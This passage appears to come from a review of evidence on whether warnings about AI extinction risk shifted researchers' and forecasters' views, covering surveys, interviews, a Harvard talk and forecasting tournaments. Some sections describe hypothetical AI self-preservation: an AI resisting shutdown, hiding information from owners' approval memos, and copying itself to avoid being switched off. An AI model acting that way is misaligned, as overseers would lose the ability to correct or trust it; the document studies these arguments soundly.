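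The direct extinction questions measure any change much less precisely, because only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions in 2022. For the first version, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 points in the mean to a rise of about 4. If one researcher in ten had raised their estimate by 30 points because of the warnings and the rest hadn't changed theirs, the mean would have risen by 3 points, and the surveys would probably have missed it. The surveys are therefore evidence against the idea that the letters frightened most of the field, but they can't rule out a large effect on a minority.

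### Why the fall does not prove a backlash

We can't tell whether the drop in concern during the year of the warnings was backlash, because we don't know what researchers would have thought without the letters. The two surveys also drew separate samples, the first from people who had published in 2021 and the second from people who had published in 2022. Nobody matched individuals across the two, so the drop could come from a change in who was working in the field.

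The move from two venues to six probably matters less. In 2023, 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues report that those participants' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

It is more troubling that 95% of respondents finished the survey in 2023 but only 73% did in 2022. As a result, 179 of the 738 people who took part in 2022 gave no usable answer to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. If these people had been half as likely as the others to give such outcomes a probability of 10% or more, the 2022 share would have been 42% instead of 48%, and the fall would shrink to about 4 points, close to the limit of what the surveys can detect. If none of them would have given 10% or more, the share would have been 36% and there would have been no fall. There's no evidence that the people who left were so unconcerned, but the size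 of the fall depends on how they would have answered.

ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys. After a year of watching it make silly mistakes, some researchers may have found talk of extinction less believable, while others may have been shaken by how much it could do. The letters could have raised concern by a few points while experience with the new systems lowered it by more, or the other way round. With only one survey before these events and one after, we can measure only their combined effect.

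Other answers suggest that the field had not turned against the warnings. The share of respondents who thought people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, whereas a backlash should have pushed it up. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents were moving towards the middle and not simply becoming more optimistic. Asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose one slower than the current speed and 39% chose a faster one. That question was new in 2023, so we don't know whether the pause letter had shifted opinion.

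Such figures can vary even when nobody has issued a famous warning. In a separate 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers the same question about HLMI's effects. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Either opinion dipped and recovered, or the two teams reached different kinds of people. A change of a few points after a letter could have similarly ordinary causes.

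Another survey round would help show whether the fall was real. AI Impacts ran one in 2024, but its results have been slow to appear. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for surveys more recent than the published ones, and Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. In January 2026 the newest post on the AI Impacts blog was still her methodological FAQ of October 2025, and in June 2026 that page still listed the results as coming "soon". If the 2024 sample is as large as the 2023 one, comparing the two could detect a change of about 2.6 points. The comparison would show whether the lower level of concern lasted, but not how the 2023 letters affected researchers when they first read them.

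### Disputes over the questions and the respondents

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told a reporter for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

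Dietterich's point about HLMI applies only to the five-way question, where 5% means 5% if such machines ever exist. The direct questions have no such condition, and the answers to them were at least as high. The broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem more likely, is harder to dismiss, because small changes in wording have large effects in these surveys. Respondents expected machines to be able to do all human *tasks* by 2047 but all human *occupations* only by 2116, although the two amount to nearly the same thing. Someone who answered 5% to a question about extinction might have given a very different answer if the question had been worded differently.

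A leading question is less of a problem for a before-and-after comparison, though. AI Impacts kept nearly all the wording the same from year to year, so if the wording raised people's estimates in 2022, it probably raised them by a similar amount in 2023. The surveys could therefore greatly overstate the level of concern and still get the change in it roughly right.

Selection is a problem for both. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey mostly drew people who get less email or want to be heard, and who are therefore more junior. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that some of its funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats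 AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

Mitchell was right that senior researchers answered less often. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. But this seems to have had little effect on the results, because the senior researchers who did respond gave similar answers to everyone else. Among all participants, 58% gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of at least 5%, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 citations or more and 56% of those with 10,000 or more. Concern was somewhat lower among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, at 48%. We might have expected a bigger gap between junior and senior researchers if the letters had worked mainly by making juniors defer to famous researchers. But juniors could also have deferred to senior critics of the letters, and the results don't show whether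 the gap had changed since 2022.

Grace answered the critics in her FAQ. She argued that most people could not have accepted or refused the invitation because of risk, since it did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third. Even if all 492 of them had been certain that AI was safe, adding them to the respondents would have left 49% of the group giving an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, so the median would have been only slightly below 5%. This calculation does not cover the more than 15,000 people who never opened the survey. Grace asked people who declined the 2024 survey to explain why, but only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned objections to the consequences of such research.

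Her best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. Those who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had discussed it a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote fears of extinction. Their median answer to the direct questions was also 5%. People already worried about AI therefore can't explain the high overall median, unless they misreported how much they had thought about it.

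But the same result makes it less clear what the 5% means. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may partly be what researchers write down when a disaster seems unlikely but not absurd. Dietterich made a similar complaint, saying he did not think most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and often inconsistent, and defends them mainly as evidence against the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. They are good enough for that, but figures produced on the spot are a poor way to measure whether a letter changed respondents' minds six months earlier.

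### Asking researchers what worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London did not ask for probabilities in their survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They argue that asking for forecasts of extinction treats respondents as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors with AI papers on a preprint server, and they analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. Asked about their greatest worry, 3,718 people answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

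| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

A year after hundreds of prominent scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, more researchers named hype than extinction as their main worry. The letters may have drawn the field's attention to extinction, but they did not make it the first concern most researchers thought of.

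The answers were split among so many categories that even the most common worry accounts for barely a tenth of them. Related fears also appear under other headings, such as alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into several categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, warned in her piece for Responsible AI UK that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". She thought that the language of existential risk had spread beyond a small group in Silicon Valley. She may be right, but the team did not ask the question before 2023, so its survey can't show whether the share had risen or fallen.

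The AI Impacts results are closer to these than the argument between the two teams suggests, because researchers in both surveys thought mostly about misuse and misinformation. In 2023 AI Impacts also showed respondents eleven worrying scenarios. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, and 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace has observed that AI researchers seem more worried about issues other than extinction.

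Grace put the response rate for the University College London survey at 4%, compared with 15% for her own AI Impacts survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues put the London rate at 7.6%. The 7.6% figure counts all 7,595 people who started the London survey, and the 4% figure counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. The London team offered no payment. People with strong opinions about AI, on either side, were probably more likely to reply.

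One of the London team's results helps explain why a warning might persuade some researchers but not others. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable. Among those who saw it as inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. As in Bengio's case, evidence of rapid progress might change a doubter's mind when a list of names would not.

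### A panel on either side of the 2025 statement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has followed individual experts since June 2025, which the AI Impacts surveys could not do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. The institute chose people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

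In the first round, in mid-2025, panel members estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence came between the two rounds, so the same people's estimates can be compared before and after it.

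According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About 74% of the 264 stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% (roughly 40 people) went up by more than one point, and 11% (roughly 29) went down by more than one. Chance could easily produce the difference between those last two groups, so much of the rise in the averages came from smaller shifts.

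The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so someone who expects AI to cure every disease and someone who expects it to wipe out humanity could both choose level 10. In the 2026 round, 57.5% of experts predicted that AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The rise of 0.20 therefore doesn't necessarily reflect growing alarm, and a statement about the dangers of superintelligence could have frightened panel members without changing their answers.

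Even as a measure of impact, the rise is a poor test of the statement, because panel members also had nine months of news about fast AI progress to react to. At the start of the 2026 round, the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate. Before the round closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that a new model from Anthropic had reached just over three hours. The median expert had predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Superforecasters, who are generalists and not the signatories' colleagues, moved about twice as far as the experts. Both groups may have been responding to public evidence of progress, with the superforecasters needing to revise their forecasts more. But the superforecasters could also have been moving towards the experts' forecasts, which the institute had published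 in November 2025.

The panel has also lost members. The comparison covers 264 people, including superforecasters, so at least 75 of the 339 experts are missing from it. If those who stayed were the most impressed by AI, their answers may not represent the whole group.

The panel's earlier results offer a different kind of evidence about deference. By mid-2025, the heads of several leading AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel rejected such short timelines, despite having heard very confident predictions from some of the best-informed people in the industry. Many of them may have discounted the predictions because company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The experts were also far from agreeing with one another. Disagreement between individuals accounted for 51% of the variation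 in forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

The panel's only estimates of the danger itself date from after the statement. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Suppose an expert holds these two estimates, thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and regards slow progress as the only alternative. Her overall risk estimate is 3.6%. If she then sees a new model and decides that rapid progress is 40% likely, her overall estimate rises to 5.2%, although she has heard no warning and no new argument about danger. An analyst who saw only the two overall estimates could easily misattribute the rise to an open letter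 published that month.

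## Researchers who heard the arguments in person

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked with 97 AI researchers, presenting the case for concern and answering their objections. Surveys of the whole field can't show how researchers respond to that kind of exchange. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of the researchers came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended.

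### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates emailed researchers cold, offering to pay them for a video call of 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation was about the benefits and risks of AI and didn't mention AI safety, so people who disliked that subject had little reason to decline. But Gates recalled a response rate below 5%, and thought this had tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time to spare and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. The participants' median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

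Gates put two arguments to them, both about an imaginary AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. The first is that researchers don't know how to translate everything the owners care about into something a machine can optimise, so a highly capable system may pursue a slightly different goal from the one the owners meant, which could be dangerous. The second is that such a system would notice that its plans fail if somebody shuts it down, and would act to protect them. If the owners approve plans on the basis of a one-page memo, for example, it can leave out whatever might make them refuse. Hinton made much the same argument about subgoals in public a year later.

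At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the first argument valid, and 55 called the second valid. At least 18 called the first argument valid at one point and invalid at another, perhaps because they had changed their minds or agreed with only part of it. Those who objected to the first argument often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that tests would catch it. Those who objected to the second said that nobody would design the system's goals that way, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen researchers thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem.

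A few researchers also seem to have changed their minds during the conversation. Thirty said that AI able to do every human job would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates's team checked the transcripts for four of the nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation.

### Five months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to do anything new in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said yes to the first question and 12 (15%) to the second. If the four who did not reply had all answered no, the share reporting a lasting effect would still be 49%.

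The first question covered a change in either direction, so a researcher who came away thinking the arguments were weaker than she had expected could also say yes. Of those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. During the interviews, 19 people told Gates they had not changed their minds, but seven of them said in July that the interview had affected their beliefs. They may have kept thinking about it, or they may have counted a new interest as an effect. Gates did not ask for risk estimates in July, so we can't tell how much anyone's estimate had changed.

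The researchers were also judging how much their own views had changed, which people do badly, as the Alabama voters showed. They were answering someone who had paid them and, by most signs, got on well with them. There was no control group, and five months of other AI news could also have affected their views. Gates could have created a control group by postponing half of the interviews until August and asking everyone the same questions about AI risk in July. If the people still waiting had given the same answers as those already interviewed, that would have meant the conversations probably had little effect.

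Gates had asked some of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested and three already did such work, but oddly, none of these 16 were among the 12 researchers who reported doing something new. This may be luck. Eleven of the interested researchers answered the follow-up, and if each had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, all 11 would still report nothing about one time in six. Most of the interested researchers had also said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive, and five months may not have been long enough for that. Almost none of the 12 had heard of AI alignment before the interview. We don't know what they did, but adding a lecture on safety to a course would count, and reading a few papers might too.

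Even if the interviews did change beliefs, the arguments may not have been the only cause. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the conversations to therapy and suggests that the relationship between two people affects how open they are, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates thought it had helped to be friendly, know the subject and have some status, such as a post at Stanford.

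Gates's organisation, Arkose, held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. About half gave feedback straight after the first call, and 78% of those said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Counting everyone who gave no feedback as a no lowers the figure to 41%. But the staff also told people about jobs and funding and introduced some to advisers. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded, and a researcher who books a call about AI safety is probably already partly persuaded. The calls are therefore better evidence that conversation helps willing people get started than that it changes minds.

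### Eight texts and 28 readers

Gates and Collin Burns also tested which introductions to AI safety appeal most to machine-learning researchers. They paid about 28 randomly selected authors from major conferences to read or watch eight introductions and rate each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, they report that participants preferred technical pieces written for a machine-learning audience, usually by machine-learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* came first, and more philosophical pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith came last. In comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence, and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear.

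These ratings don't establish that researchers listen more to fellow researchers, because the pieces also differed in content. Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction, while Cotra and Carlsmith address catastrophe much more directly. Readers may have preferred Steinhardt because of who he is, because he defends a less controversial claim, or because he stays closer to existing systems. The ranking also doesn't follow prestige closely. A talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came near the top, while Stuart Russell, whose textbook is standard in the field, landed in the middle.

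Readers can also like a text without being persuaded by it. One commenter pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won, and another wished that Gates and Burns had asked readers how much each piece changed their minds. All the readers read the eight pieces in a set order, so an early piece could have influenced their reactions to later ones.

Another commenter suggested repeating the test with half of the readers getting Cotra's essay under her own name and half under a famous professor's, so that any difference in ratings beyond chance would have to come from the name. Gates replied that they would probably lack the time, money and access to researchers, but already considered it fairly clear that status matters, partly because of a lot of anecdotal evidence. Such a test would need far more than 28 people. If ratings of the same text typically differ from their average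 by 1.5 points, comparing two groups of 14 could only detect an effect of more than about one point on the seven-point scale.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares collected risk estimates before and after people heard the case. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One objection was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

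Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. This overstates the change, since the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. The ranges also distort individual changes, because a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change while a move from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points.

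The change depended heavily on how familiar people said they had been with the arguments. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about them.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

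We would expect this pattern if people were responding to the arguments themselves, since those who had heard them before learned less. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who was surprised by much of what she heard might have concluded that she had known only "a little" beforehand, which would produce part of the pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

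The ten "experts" had rated their own knowledge of the arguments as expert and were not necessarily AI researchers. Only two changed their answers, both downwards. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, two people would both move down a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the event reassured experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objections, but two people are too few to need an explanation.

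None of the ten experts moved up, which is more informative. If each had been as likely to move up as a newcomer (60%), the chance of this would have been about one in 10,000. If each had been as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal" (22%), it would have been about one in twelve. We can be fairly confident that the experts reacted differently from the newcomers, but not that they reacted differently from other well-read attendees.

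The attendees had also chosen to spend an evening at a talk about extinction, and only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second. If none of them raised their estimates, the share who did would be 22% instead of 33%. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the study. He and Kestin did not follow up with attendees, so nobody knows whether the higher estimates lasted.

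### Does learning cause concern, or concern learning?

If newcomers become more worried when they hear the arguments, researchers who dismiss the danger may not know them. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, appears to support this. Field asked 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, how well they knew various terms from AI safety. Most (63%) had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Gates's second argument, or knew only the name. Field also asked about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among the experts who knew little about it, 41% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it better.

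But the concern may have come first. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge. They need the vocabulary for their jobs, and many probably took those jobs because they were worried. This small group could account for much of the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, which was only −0.23 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). If the safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and answers varied about as much as they usually do on such scales, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.19.

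Expecting human-level AI within their lifetimes could also lead researchers both to read about its dangers and to fear them. In Gates's interviews, people who thought such AI would never arrive were less likely to accept either argument.

An experimenter has to assign at random who learns what to separate these explanations, and Field did this on a small scale. Each participant rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Some read Russell on alignment, from the same essay that Gates and Burns had used. Others read Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI that avoided the subject of extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their views by a statistically significant amount,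 although there was a slight trend towards more concern.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, comparing two texts by their readers' final answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated would only detect a difference of at least about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but could still miss a small effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and readers had no one to respond to their objections. Field's result is evidence against a large effect from a short text, but a long conversation might have a larger effect.

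People who know the arguments well are also not reliably more worried. At Harvard, they did not give higher estimates before the event than people who hardly knew the arguments. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median stayed at 5%, and respondents who had given the subject little thought gave the same median as everyone else. The Harvard comparison may be misleading, though, because people who had studied the arguments and rejected them had little reason to attend.

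Still, the newcomers at Harvard gave their first and second answers about an hour apart, so worried people seeking out the arguments can't explain why their estimates rose. Something about the evening raised them, most likely the arguments. Together with Gates's follow-up, this suggests that reasons given in conversation change some minds, mostly among people new to the question. The evidence that these changes last comes almost entirely from researchers' own reports. Few of the people in these studies were committed opponents, and other studies have examined such opponents through much longer exchanges.

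Conversations like these have also been too rare to affect the field as a whole. Together, Gates and Arkose spoke to about 400 people. If half of them had raised their estimate of the chance of disaster from below 10% to 10% or more, that would be 200 people, or 1% of a population the size of AI Impacts' 2023 mailing list. That change is too small for AI Impacts' surveys to detect.

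## Experts who saw each other's estimates: a tournament, a debate and a Delphi panel

The researchers whom Gates interviewed and the audience that Soares addressed encountered the case for concern in a single sitting, but participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to consider it. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various global disasters, saw each other's numbers and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change, and the rest were superforecasters. The superforecasters finished slightly less worried about AI than they started, which is the opposite of what one would expect if experts' fears persuade informed outsiders who hear the reasons.

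### Four stages and a prize for useful reasons

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the tournament's organisers about how it worked. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's answers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more. At every stage participants wrote down their reasons as well as their numbers, and they produced more than five million words.

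Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers hoped this would reward people for sharing their best arguments, but a team of sceptics may find a sceptical argument more useful than an alarming one. Participants also spent weeks with people like themselves before they met the other side, which gave them time to settle into a position.

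Paying for accuracy was harder, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 on the short-term questions. For the later dates, it asked people to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions that would soon have answers. Forecasters rewarded this way did as well as forecasters scored on the actual outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. This method could encourage herding if people reported the group's likely answer as their own, so the institute also asked everyone for a personal estimate, with no money attached, and used those estimates in its main results.

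### Both groups moved down

In the private first stage, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the final figures came from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, and that extinction meant a world population below 5,000.

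The gap between the two groups shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but only because the experts' median fell further than the superforecasters'. In a compromise, the superforecasters would have raised their estimate, but they lowered it slightly after reading the experts' reasons for months. The experts' figure was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times at the end.

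Even the experts' fall from 6% to 3% may not mean that any of them changed their minds, because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Suppose nine experts start with estimates of 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 20%, with a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median of the other seven is 3%, although nobody has revised an estimate. Karger thinks that those who left would not have moved much anyway, but their leaving could still have changed the median.

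He puts little weight on the change for other reasons too. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if we treat each person's forecast as independent, and forecasts from people who have spent months on the same team are not. The news at the time may also have reassured some experts that more people were working on AI safety. In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially moved the other.

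The estimates may be too imprecise to show small changes. The institute also asked several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed them the known odds of some rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. A follow-up showed that some of them were just picking the lowest odds offered. Nobody has tried this on the experts or superforecasters, who should be more used to small probabilities. Still, if a change of format can move an estimate that far, we can learn very little from the difference between 0.5% and 0.38%.

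### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Some critics of the tournament thought participants had covered too many subjects and engaged too little with each other. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another project on a single subject, with 22 people it picked because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given very low figures in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

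For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, questioned outside experts and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves humanity very small in number or destitute for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

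Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had been giving AI risk more attention since the release of GPT-4. The pause letter came out just before the project began, and Hinton's resignation made the news in the middle of it, so these warnings were probably part of what the three had noticed. A warning can therefore lower the risk estimate of a colleague who agrees with it, because she thinks the technology is as dangerous as before but now expects people to do more about it. A survey that records only estimates would not distinguish her from someone who lowered her estimate in reaction against the warning.

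Opponents who work together usually seem to change their views only slightly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such research projects and found that the projects usually ended with a deeper understanding of the problem and no clear winner. The survey covered only people who finished their projects, so it probably misses the worst disputes.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

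The 22 participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered soon and whose answers would change somebody's estimate. One of the best they found was whether, by 2030, the evaluation organisation METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, all without human help.

The sceptics thought this very unlikely, at about 1%. If it happened, they said, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase, but we can work out how little they expected the question to move them. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates a person would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Someone who expects future evidence to make her more worried on average should already be more worried now. If x is the sceptic's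 estimate after a "no", then

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x ≈ 0.09%.

So she is 99% sure that by 2030 she will have moved from 0.1% to 0.09%.

The concerned participants' estimates could change more. A "no" would reassure them, because AI would have gone through years of progress without showing these abilities. The institute gives an invented example of a question about as useful as the best ones that at least half of each group could find. In it, a participant whose estimate is 25% sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower it to 6.2%. Without that news, her estimate would rise to 29.7%, so the weighted average is again 25%. She doesn't expect the good news, and even at 6.2% her estimate would be about fifty times the median sceptic's.

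The METR question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5. The institute had hoped for a larger reduction, but points out that a single question is unlikely to bring together the estimates of people who disagree this much, or they would already disagree less.

The wording could also cause confusion. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what counts as avoiding shutdown. An AI that rents servers from several companies, so that one copy can replace another, is much easier to build than one that breaks into secure computing centres and hides there. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would not be enough to answer the question, because an AI would also have to copy itself and resist being switched off.

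### Why so few people changed their minds

Lack of effort and misunderstanding explain little of this. Participants in the debate spent 25 to 100 hours each on it, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the concerned group spent less than half as long as the sceptics. Nobody knows what another few hundred hours would have done, though Karger sees no sign that they would have helped.

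The two sides also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which more intelligent newcomers have often driven others extinct, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted a demonstration of a dangerous system. Even if each step is plausible, such an argument will not persuade someone who thinks arguments of this kind are usually wrong, however well they understand it.

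The tournament offers a partial test. People who gave high figures for one kind of disaster tended to give high figures for others, as we'd expect if they differed about how fragile the world is. But someone who thinks that AI will make biological weapons easier to build would also give high figures for both, without being gloomy in general. And the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything:

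| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about asteroids, where they had a long record to count from, and disagreed where they had to rely on judgement. Karger has suggested asking both groups how close the world came to nuclear disaster in the Cold War. If their answers matched their views on AI, that would be better evidence of a general difference in outlook, because the question doesn't involve AI.

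Distrust probably played some part. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. Each side had reasons to discount the other. Superforecasters have earned their record on short-term questions about politics and economics, and many of the experts had chosen their careers because they were worried about the risks. But we can't tell from anecdotes how common this attitude was, and people can summarise an opponent's argument without trusting his judgement. To test whether distrust mattered, the organisers would have to ask participants how competent they thought the other side was, and check whether those who thought more highly of it moved their estimates further.

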